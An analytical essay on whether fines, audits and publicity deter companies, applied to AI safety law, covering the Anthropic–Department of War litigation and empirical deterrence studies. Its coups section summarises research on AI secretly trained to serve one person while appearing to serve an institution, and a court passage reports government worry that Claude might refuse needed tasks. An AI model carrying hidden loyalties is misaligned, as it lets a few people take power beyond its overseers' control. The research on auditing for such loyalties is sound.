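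A customer or evaluator might likewise claim a legitimate interest in keeping a safety control effective. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) explores this idea for the human oversight of AI that EU law requires. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has accepted a legitimate interest in keeping professionals able to step in when an AI system fails. His model suggests that this could persist, with courts not protecting an interest they do not see in the market and companies not building a market around promises that courts may refuse to enforce. This result is theoretical, and Bauer had no data to estimate how likely it is.

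Private parties can partly avoid the problem by rewarding compliance. A customer could agree to pay $100 million for a model and another $50 million once an independent evaluator confirms that the developer ran the promised tests. If the developer skips the tests, it never earns the extra $50 million, so no court has to enforce a penalty. But the reward can't exceed what somebody is willing to pay, which is unlikely to reach $2 billion for one test. Legislatures don't have this limit, since they can punish a broken safety promise without proof that anyone suffered a loss.

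### Governments: Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US government penalized Anthropic for keeping restrictions on the use of its Claude models. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) had been using Claude under a contract that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

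The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes months of civil negotiation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept the clause. He warned that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

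Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes, so two courts heard the dispute.

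Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. Even a $2 billion loss would be 2,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. The threat was also unusually credible because the government was the customer and did not have to detect anything. Anthropic still did not give in. The effect on other developers is harder to judge, but Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised concerns like its own, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break.

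On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in California. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252, the statute at issue, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.

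Lin also thought the government's conduct contradicted its stated fears. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before he called it a threat. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, the official who had written the risk assessment emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it.

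On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached a different result under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. The National Law Review reports that the court held 2–1 that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

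The majority pointed to government tasks that Claude had refused and to a disagreement over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas military operation. How strongly these examples support the majority is debatable. Lin's ruling describes refusals at a health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version, and says Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. It also records Amodei's confirmation that Anthropic did not object to the military use. The majority's broader point was that Anthropic could train restrictions into a future version before delivering it, which does not depend on either episode. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same and that the department tests each new model.

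Both courts can be right about the statutes, since only one of the statutes requires an adversary. Their constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions, and that a chance to object afterwards was enough. It also doubted that the designation had harmed Anthropic's reputation much, noting that the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion.

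Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words around it to cover only subversive or deceptive conduct. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. The National Law Review adds that the ruling could apply to ordinary products, such as software whose seller can cut off customers who do not pay.

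The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling still blocks the wider ban across the government and the boycott by defence contractors. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

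### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's supporters see Anthropic as the party trying to capture a public decision. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, argues that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it means well. This argument has force because voters did not choose Amodei and, according to the department, Anthropic's leaders had said that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its restrictions. A commander could hardly rely on a weapon under that condition.

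The safety argument for private restrictions is that a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails, and that a mistake by an autonomous weapon can kill people before anyone corrects it. A promise to obey the law also protects people less when the law is older than the technology. In that case, private restrictions may be one of the few safeguards against a government that wants to use AI on its own citizens. They are fragile, however, because they depend on the developer's good judgement and the government can often find a less demanding supplier.

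Both arguments are compatible with the department buying from someone else, which Anthropic accepted and Lin expressly allowed. The democratic argument justifies ending a contract, but it does much less to justify forbidding an aircraft manufacturer to use Claude for its payroll, since that ban would not give commanders any more control over their weapons. The narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is harder to judge. The department needs some way to keep a product it distrusts out of its contractors' work, but if a safety restriction is enough to justify a security designation, developers have a strong reason not to write such restrictions.

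The law also imposes little penalty on officials who apply unlawful pressure. Lin's judgment cancelled the designation before her and forbade further enforcement, but it did not order anyone to pay damages or a fine. An official who expects to lose in court six months later may still think a threat is worth making, because the company might give in first.

### Hidden control of models by a few people

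A more extreme form of capture would be a head of government or company executive using AI to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger for the research group Forethought in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have traditionally required the help of soldiers and officials, who may refuse. AI systems could replace many of them, and developers could secretly train these systems to serve one person while appearing to serve an institution.

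Existing law punishes attempts to overthrow a government. In the United States, seditious conspiracy carries up to 20 years in prison. But a successful plotter would control the prosecutors, so the penalty matters only if the plot fails. If plotters think they have a 70 percent chance of success, they face only a 30 percent chance of punishment, even if every failed plot is punished. The law therefore needs to catch plotters while they are preparing, when the courts and police are still independent.

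Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments use legislation, regulation and purchasing contracts to require precautions from developers. These include auditing models and their training data for secret loyalties, securing models even against senior executives, and preventing a small group from having exclusive access to the most powerful systems. They also recommend that the legislature, as well as the executive, have the technical expertise to oversee developers. For the government's own AI, they propose rules that prohibit it from serving partisan interests and prevent any one person from directing enough military systems to stage a coup.

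These recommendations would create duties that a prosecutor or regulator could enforce before a coup began, though they set no penalties. An engineer who hid a loyalty in a model could then face charges for that act alone. Davidson and colleagues also want developers to write rules against assisting coups into their terms for government customers and to train models to follow them, which would put developers in Anthropic's position. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the supply chain law, a department that objected to such a rule could try to designate the developer a security risk for building it into a model.

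## Experiments and surveys on how companies respond to penalties

In the economic model, companies break a rule less often when the penalty grows or becomes more likely. Researchers have tested this by interviewing executives, asking managers what they would do in fictional situations, and changing fines or audits for a randomly chosen group. Their subjects ranged from parents to chemical manufacturers. None closely resembled a frontier developer, so how far each result applies to AI depends on why people reacted as they did.

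### Executives and the expected penalty

Australian nursing homes provided an unusually direct test of the expected penalty, p × F. After scandals about neglected residents, the federal government introduced 31 standards of care in 1987 and sent teams to check them. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1991) interviewed the chief executives of 410 homes after an inspection. Each executive estimated the chance that the government would find out if the home kept breaching six standards, the chance of each punishment if it did, and how severe that punishment would be. The punishments ranged from a $2,000 fine to the loss of the home's licence. Braithwaite and Makkai multiplied the three estimates and added up the results to get the total penalty each executive expected.

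This total had almost no correlation with inspectors' ratings of how well the homes complied (−0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Executives who thought their state government would probably detect a breach ran slightly more compliant homes, with a correlation of 0.1, but the link disappeared when Braithwaite and Makkai put all the possible punishments into one model. They then looked for groups on whom deterrence might work better, such as owners, for-profit homes and unemotional executives, and found none. In *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) tested the theory again with data collected over time and found that it still had little general power to explain compliance.

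The 1991 study had some weaknesses. Some executives admitted they were guessing, and nobody measured what a home gained by breaking the rules. The average home already met most of the standards, and the average executive put the chance of federal detection at 76 percent, so the study included fewer people who expected to get away with a breach.

Braithwaite and Makkai chose nursing homes because the head of a home with about 40 employees controls nearly everything in it, so a threat of punishment that worked on the head should have worked on the organisation. A frontier developer has many layers of management, and an engineer who cuts a test short may never have thought about the fine. But the developer employs lawyers to estimate legal risks, and the sums at stake justify the effort. The deterrence formula may therefore describe a developer's board better than it described the nursing homes,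 but describe its engineering teams less well.

### News of other companies' penalties

General deterrence depends on companies hearing about penalties imposed on others. In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) picked eight serious cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced in 2000. The punishments included a $9 million civil penalty for a steel company and 41 months in prison for illegal asbestos removal. The researchers then telephoned 233 firms in the same industries and asked what they knew about the cases.

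Only 42 percent of the firms surveyed recognised the case from their own industry. But 89 percent remembered a fine against some other company, and 63 percent said news of such fines had at some point led them to act. Most of those that acted had reviewed their environmental programmes, and about a third of all firms had changed their equipment.

Firms were no more likely to have acted if they expected a larger fine for the offence in their industry's case, or if they thought detection and a fine were more probable. Most of those willing to guess the fine put it at roughly a tenth of the real figure or less. Firms that could describe particular cases were more likely to have acted, as were firms with at least 100 employees. Thornton and colleagues concluded that most firms already meant to comply, so news of a penalty mainly reminded them to check their routines and reassured them that competitors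 who cheated got caught.

The 63 percent figure is self-reported and covers anything the firms had ever done in response to any penalty. The researchers roughly estimate that only 10 to 20 percent of firms had responded to the specific case from their industry.

Frontier developers should be much less likely to be unaware of penalties against rivals, because there are only a few of them and their lawyers will study any such penalty closely. The size of a penalty could therefore matter more to them than it did to a small electroplating firm. Penalties may also matter more as reassurance that other developers are complying. One reason to skip a safety control in a race is the belief that everyone else is skipping theirs, and a fine against one developer could weaken that belief even if the fine was smaller than the gain from the breach. A token fine might instead strengthen the belief by showing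 other developers how little the breach cost.

### Certainty and severity

Research on crime by individuals has repeatedly found that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. Braithwaite and Makkai reviewed earlier surveys, mostly about juvenile delinquency and tax, and found reasonable evidence that people obey the law more when they think punishment is likely, but very little that they obey it more when they think punishment is harsh. This fits poorly with the simple economic model, in which doubling the penalty has the same effect on a risk-neutral offender as doubling the probability of punishment.

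The difference has several plausible explanations. People often don't know what the penalty is, as Thornton and colleagues found even among professionals. Some consequences of getting caught, such as embarrassment or a lost job, don't depend on the official punishment. And if the state almost never imposes the maximum penalty, raising it may not change the punishment people expect.

This finding is less certain for organisations. The nursing-home study found partial support for a deterrent effect from the certainty of detection but none from the certainty of punishment, and in the study by Thornton and colleagues neither the likelihood nor the size of a fine predicted action. A survey by Oregon DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, fits the finding better. In that survey, 38 percent of companies had made changes after hearing about its inspections, but only 14 percent had done so after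 hearing about penalties against other firms. This may be because inspections are more common than penalties, so companies hear about more of them. A review of the wider research for the EPA was more positive, finding that monitoring and enforcement together deter both the firms they target and others.

Scenario experiments can separate the effects of different consequences more clearly because the researcher decides what the manager in the story faces. Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, gave two groups of business managers short stories about two types of environmental offence, varied the details, and measured how willing the managers were to take part. Credible legal penalties worked best, along with the likelihood and seriousness of being found out by people who mattered to the managers within the firm.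 Severity therefore did matter when the consequences were personal. In earlier scenario studies that Simpson and colleagues reviewed, managers also expected legal penalties to be more severe when they targeted individuals and not just the company.

A manager who refuses to break the law in a hypothetical scenario doesn't risk losing a bonus or promotion, so refusing is easier than it would be at work. The result about colleagues might still apply well to AI. Skilled researchers can usually find another employer, so a developer has reason to care whether skipping a safety test would disgust its staff. But if most of the staff believe that winning the AI race is the best way to keep the world safe, the same social pressure could favour skipping the test.

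### Independent audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence that detection changes what companies do comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories must submit an emissions audit every year. The penalties were already severe on paper. A factory that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. But factories chose and paid their own auditors. The average price, about 24,000 rupees, was well below the cost of taking all the required measurements, and some auditors evidently did not take them.

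For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this system for two years at about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, accurate auditors earned more than inaccurate ones.

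Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit, often by a small margin that would not attract attention. The new system cut such false reports by 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest auditors.

The factories then polluted less, although nobody had raised the penalties. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an accurate report, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors found a factory at more than ten times the limit,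 but in under 10 percent of cases where the factory was less than 50 percent over. Better detection therefore reduced pollution mainly at factories likely to face a serious penalty, and had little effect on those that would usually have received only a letter.

The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the reduction, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings. They also introduced most of the changes together, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped.

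In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had the regulator double its inspections of a group of factories and assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers suspect that the extra visits went to the wrong factories, because the regulator was already concentrating on the worst offenders. It visited half the factories less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to pollute most ten times. In the researchers' simulations, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

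Targeting should be easier in AI because a regulator can watch all of the handful of frontier developers. The lesson about auditors is more worrying, since Illinois will require large developers to hire their own auditors, an arrangement similar to the one that failed in Gujarat. Gujarat's reform would be hard to copy because it had more than 30 audit firms to assign, while few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Engineers in Gujarat could also check an auditor by measuring the same chimney again and comparing the number with a legal limit. AI evaluation has no such number, so a second evaluator's disagreement would not prove that the first had been lenient.

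### Audit threats and expert advice

An experiment with taxpayers suggests that rich and well-advised people may react to the threat of an audit differently from everyone else. In 1995, 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers in Minnesota received a letter warning that the state would closely examine the returns they were about to file. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 2001) compared them with a group that got no letter. Taxpayers with low and middle incomes paid more than the comparison group, as the theory predicts. The effect was much stronger among those with more opportunity to cheat, such as farmers and the self-employed, whose income is harder for the state to check. But the tax reported by high-income people fell sharply relative to the comparison group.

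An earlier version of the study, *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), suggests that an audit can work like a negotiation. A wealthy taxpayer who expects an audit may report a low figure as an opening offer and rely on an accountant to defend it. Because audits don't always uncover everything, the final bill may still be lower than if the taxpayer had reported honestly. This explanation fits the result, but the experiment did not test it directly, and the finding rests on the high-income part of a fairly small sample.

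Of all these subjects, high-income taxpayers probably have the most in common with a frontier developer, because both can pay experts to argue with the state. Instead of running a certain test, a developer that expects an audit might pay for a legal memo explaining why its safety framework never required it. This would work better the vaguer the framework is.

A weak audit may even reduce compliance. Kasper and Alm's *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance* reports a laboratory experiment that varied how much undeclared income an audit uncovered. Participants became more honest after an effective audit and less honest after an ineffective one. Laboratory subjects are not corporations, but the same reasoning applies to a developer. If the first auditor misses a serious breach, the company learns that the probability of detection, p, is lower than it had feared.

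### When a fine becomes a price

In the best-known experiment on fines, the penalty failed even though detection was practically certain. In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind when they didn't. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for parents who came at least ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

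Late pick-ups at the six centres rose from an average of 8 a week to 16 while the fine was in force. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, and late pick-ups averaged 19 a week over the last four weeks. At the other four centres, the average stayed between 8 and 10 throughout.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that they cannot tell from their data which is right. The first is that the fine gave parents information. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents could only guess what would happen if they abused the teachers' patience, and perhaps feared that the centre would expel their child. The fine suggested that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. The second is that the fine changed which social norm parents applied. They had thought of the teacher's extra time as a favour that it would be wrong to exploit, but once it had a price, they felt free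 to buy as much as they liked. A separate experiment gives the second explanation some support. People promised a tiny payment for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than people promised nothing extra.

The study covered ten day-care centres in one part of one city, and the fine was less than a babysitter charged for an hour, so the results do not show that fines in general backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

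Both explanations could apply to a small penalty on a large AI company, although neither fits completely. A developer's lawyers know far more about the possible consequences of a breach than the parents did, and SB 53's $1 million cap does not protect a developer from damages suits or angry customers. But before the law, a developer that broke its own safety framework could not be sure how the state would react, and now it knows the maximum fine. The greater danger may be that employees who saw a promised test as a moral obligation start to see it as something the company can pay to avoid. In Haifa, parents did not return to their old restraint in the four weeks after the fine was removed, so a legislature that began with a token fine might not be able to undo the damage by repealing it.

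## Statistical studies of fines and inspections

Researchers have used decades of regulatory records to study whether fines and inspections deter violations by companies. Regulators mostly inspect and punish companies they already suspect, so heavily inspected companies can have more violations than others even if every inspection prevents some. Studies disagree partly because they handle this problem differently.

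### Pooling the evidence

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime. Punishments alone had no significant effect. Regulatory policy, such as inspections, significantly reduced offending by companies, but not in every type of study. Only combinations of measures consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals.

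Researchers pool studies of different subjects, such as oil spills and price-fixing, by converting each result into an effect size, a number without units. One kind is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If inspected firms average four violations a year, other firms average five, and the standard deviation is five, the effect size is 0.2, which researchers usually consider small. Another kind is a correlation, for example between the size of fines and the number of later offences.

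*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier review by the same team, found only weak evidence that punishment deters companies. Ten studies that correlated punishment with offending by companies had an average effect of 0.083 in the direction of deterrence, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.18. That result could be due to chance, but it is also consistent with a real effect as large as the 0.114 that the team found for combined measures. The effect for combined measures was statistically significant but explains only about 1 percent of the variation in offending.

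The results on inspections and other regulatory policies were contradictory. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found a large average effect of 0.87, while 18 correlational studies found a slight effect in the opposite direction. Simpson and colleagues speculate that too much regulation might provoke defiance. Another possible explanation is that inspectors visit the worst companies most often. *When and Why Do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) found the expected link between enforcement and compliance at American paper mills after accounting for how regulators choose their targets. Mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections than other mills, but more to other enforcement actions.

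The 2014 review's finding about combined measures is also less clear than it sounds, because the category included studies that had merged several measures into one index, such as managers' estimates of the chances of both inspection and prosecution. A broad index can predict behaviour better just because it contains more information. The finding therefore doesn't prove that adding inspections to fines works better than spending the same money on fines alone.

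John Braithwaite, who co-wrote the nursing-home study, called the conclusions of the 2016 meta-analysis credible within the limits of the data. His main criticism, in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), is that researchers should measure harm as well as crime. Legislators care about workplace safety violations mainly because they want fewer deaths and injuries, but the meta-analysis did not include studies linking inspections to lower injury rates. The same problem would arise with AI if a law made developers file better paperwork without making their models safer. AI catastrophes are too rare to count, however, so researchers would have to rely on less direct measures.

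In a later article, *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* (2022), Braithwaite argues that there is little evidence that punishment deters companies, and much stronger evidence for detection followed by a mix of responses. He still wants more companies prosecuted, because he thinks no country has yet punished corporate crime enough to prevent it. If he is right, many studies have measured the effect of penalties that were too small or too rare to work.

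### Three studies that found strong effects

The paper industry also provides some of the best evidence that fines reduce violations. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large American mills from 1988 to 1996. An additional fine for water pollution cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. In a state with 20 mills, where 2 percent break the limits in an average month (close to the study's rate), violations would fall from about five a year to fewer than two.

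Shimshack and Ward think every mill learned from the fine that the regulator was willing to punish. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and one more inspection had much less effect than one more fine. Inspections could still be useful, since the mills already received about one a year and regulators used them to check the mills' reports.

Two features of the study help separate cause from correlation. Shimshack and Ward compared fines with violations in the following year, so the fines came first. They also had monthly pollution reports from every mill, so they did not depend on inspectors to find violations. The mills wrote these reports themselves, but employees could go to prison for falsifying them, and reported compliance did not change noticeably when an inspector was present. However, a state that starts fining polluters may also be getting tougher in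 other ways, which could explain part of the change attributed to the fine.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used a method that identifies cause more clearly, called a regression discontinuity. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces whose safety penalties exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a company penalized $39,000 probably resembled one penalized $41,000, but only the second would get a press release. Any sudden difference in later compliance at the cutoff is therefore likely to come from the publicity.

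After OSHA issued a press release about a company's violations, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other companies within about three miles, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. But companies improved only where unions were strong, probably because bad publicity gave workers more power to demand changes and unions helped them use it.

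Companies on either side of the cutoff paid nearly the same penalty, so the study measures the effect of publicity rather than a larger fine. A press release about a frontier developer would add less, since newspapers would report the case anyway. Workers may matter more, since AI researchers have bargaining power even without unions.

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), by Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer, examines whether regulators should treat repeat offenders more harshly. Under American air pollution law, a plant with serious or repeated violations can become a "high priority violator" and face much larger fines. The economists modeled how plants decide whether to invest in cleaner equipment, and used plants' actual choices to estimate how burdensome they found investment, fines and high-priority status. When they simulated a system that collected the same total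 in fines but did not escalate them for repeat offenders, pollution damage rose by 164 percent.

Escalation works in the model because a minor violation costs a plant the first fine and also moves it closer to the status that brings large fines, so the plant has a reason to invest before those begin. This result depends on the model correctly describing how plants make decisions, since no regulator actually removed escalation. New York and Illinois have a mild form of escalation, with caps that triple after a first violation, but even the higher cap is too low to deter a large developer.

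### Companies that offend again

If fines deter the companies that pay them, repeat offending should be rare. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies that followed companies over time. Many companies broke the law occasionally, some chronically and others never. The oldest such study, by the sociologist Edwin Sutherland, covered 70 large American corporations over an average of 45 years. Most had at least one violation, and some had enough to count as chronic offenders.

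These figures are hard to interpret. A company with 100,000 employees has more chances to break the law than one with 100, and nobody knows how often the chronic offenders would have broken it if they had never been punished. Companies also rarely face criminal penalties, so the figures provide little evidence of what effect those penalties would have.

Another difficulty is that a company fined twice did not necessarily begin a new offence after the first fine. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and The Conversation's *Why fines alone cannot stop big tech from behaving badly* (2026) lists a fine of nearly €3 billion in September 2025 for abuses in online advertising. The Commission dated the advertising abuse to at least 2014, three years before the shopping fine. The earlier fine therefore could not have prevented the abuse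 from starting, although it evidently did not lead Google to stop.

### Fines compared with gains

Studies of cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to raise prices, come closest to comparing penalties with what offenders earn. In *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy* (2012), John Connor and Robert Lande added up American fines, damages and prison terms, converting the prison terms into money. They estimated that the total was 9 to 21 percent of what it should be. If a cartel expects to earn $100 million and has a 1-in-4 chance of being caught, the penalty should be at least $400 million, but on their estimate it would be between $36 million and $84 million.

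The estimate depends on the chance of detection and the amount by which cartels raise prices, both of which are hard to know. Connor and Lande had earlier put the average price increase at 31 to 49 percent. Marcel Boyer and Rachidi Kotchoni, in *How Much Do Cartel Overcharge?* (2015), corrected a later version of Connor's data for several kinds of bias and got about 15 percent. Even if cartels earned only half of what Connor and Lande assumed, penalties would still fall well short, at 18 to 42 percent of the necessary level.

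No comparable estimate exists for breaches of AI safety rules. A cartel's gain is the extra money its customers paid, while the gain from skipping a safety test may be a slightly better chance of winning an ongoing race.

### What happens to the share price

A fine might also deter by frightening investors. To measure this, economists compare a company's share price after bad news with the price expected from movements in the rest of the market. They subtract the fine and other direct costs from the company's loss in market value and treat the rest as damage to its reputation.

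John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo compared the reputational losses of British financial companies with their financial penalties in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017). The reputational loss was almost nine times the penalty on average, but it occurred only when the company had wronged people who traded with it, such as customers and investors. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly similarly found that American companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little or none of the loss was reputational.

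AI safety breaches may resemble pollution more than financial fraud. If a developer skips testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, the people at risk are mostly not its customers, who may still like the product. The developer would probably lose more business from a breach that exposed customers' data.

Share prices can mislead when investors already expect a penalty. In April 2019 Facebook announced that it expected to pay $3 billion to $5 billion over privacy violations, so its share price already reflected most of the cost by July, when news broke that American regulators had approved a $5 billion settlement. The shares rose by almost 2 percent on the news, adding roughly $10 billion to the company's value. Investors may have been relieved that the settlement did not restrict Facebook's business more, so the rise does not prove that the fine was trivial, as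 many people concluded.

### European data-protection fines

European data-protection law allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover, a higher percentage than the AI Act sets for developers of general-purpose models. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of outside technology companies, such as advertising networks, fell by 15 percent for European users in the week after enforcement of the law began in May 2018. By the end of the year, it had returned to its earlier level. Website owners may have become less afraid of punishment as months passed with few fines, though the researchers could not observe this fear directly.

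Later fines on large companies had more specific effects. At the end of 2021, the French data-protection authority fined Google €150 million because users could accept tracking cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. It also threatened a further €100,000 a day if Google did not fix this within three months. Google introduced a "reject all" button in April 2022. The order specified exactly what Google had to change, and anyone could check whether it had done so. In September 2025 the same authority fined Google €325 million, partly for other cookie violations, so obeying the first order had not led Google to follow cookie rules in general.

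Meta responded to its fines more slowly. In January 2023, the Irish regulator fined it €390 million for using its contract with users as the legal basis for personalized advertising. Meta switched to another legal basis that April. In November, after further pressure from courts and regulators, it let users choose between consenting to personalized advertising and paying for a version without ads. The European Commission considered that choice inadequate and fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 under a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. Each step gave users a little more control, but Meta's advertising business continued.

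### The case for very large fines

The usual reply is that these fines were too small. *Antitrust Mega Fines in Digital Markets and Their Impact on Compliance* (Nizza and Poncibò, 2024) argues that exceptionally large fines can make even a profitable violation unattractive, and that European fines have led some technology companies to change their practices. Its mathematical model includes the chance of detection, the revenue from the violation, the cost of compliance and the company's sensitivity to fines. In the model, a large enough fine deters any company that is sensitive to fines. It is hard to measure how sensitive real companies are, and examples of companies that changed after a fine are not enough to establish this unless we also know what those companies would have done without the fine.

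Their view has some outside support. A handbook chapter, also called *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), draws heavily on the meta-analysis and concludes that financial penalties seem to work only in the short term and only when they are very high. Apple's recent conduct is also consistent with their view. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could direct customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. Apple appealed, but in June it changed its European rules shortly before the Commission could start imposing daily penalties for continued non-compliance. These could have reached 5 percent of Apple's average daily worldwide turnover, or more than $50 million a day. The threat of future payments may have mattered more than the fine, which Apple owed whatever it did next.

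The speed and certainty of punishment may also explain part of Europe's influence. Nizza and Poncibò note that the Commission can impose an antitrust fine itself, while American agencies generally have to persuade a judge to impose one. A company facing the Commission therefore has more reason to expect punishment, whatever the size of the fine.

### How quickly technology companies earn back their fines

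Critics often say that large technology companies can pay their fines with a few weeks' cash. Decision Marketing's *Call for bigger teeth to bite big tech as $8bn fines fail* reports Proton's estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta could pay their 2025 fines, $7.8 billion in total, in 28 days. Proton has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells privacy services that compete with some of Google's products.

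The table combines Proton's totals for fines with cash flow and profit from the companies' own accounts. Free cash flow is the cash left after running the business and paying for equipment and buildings. The figures are for 2025, though Apple's financial year ended in September.

| Company | Fines | Free cash flow | Net profit | Days of free cash flow | Days of net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
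| Alphabet | $4.2 billion | $73 billion | $132 billion | 21 | 12 |
| Amazon | $2.5 billion | $11 billion | $78 billion | 81 | 12 |
| Apple | $0.85 billion | $99 billion | $112 billion | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | $0.23 billion | $44 billion | $60 billion | 2 | 1 |
| All four | $7.8 billion | $227 billion | $382 billion | 13 | 7 |

The four companies could have paid even faster than Proton's estimate of 28 days if they had pooled their money. That estimate appears to be the plain average of their separate times, and Amazon's time raises it a great deal. Heavy spending on data centres left Amazon with little free cash flow, but its fines came to only 12 days of profit. Of its $2.5 billion, $1.5 billion was strictly not a fine but refunds to Prime subscribers.

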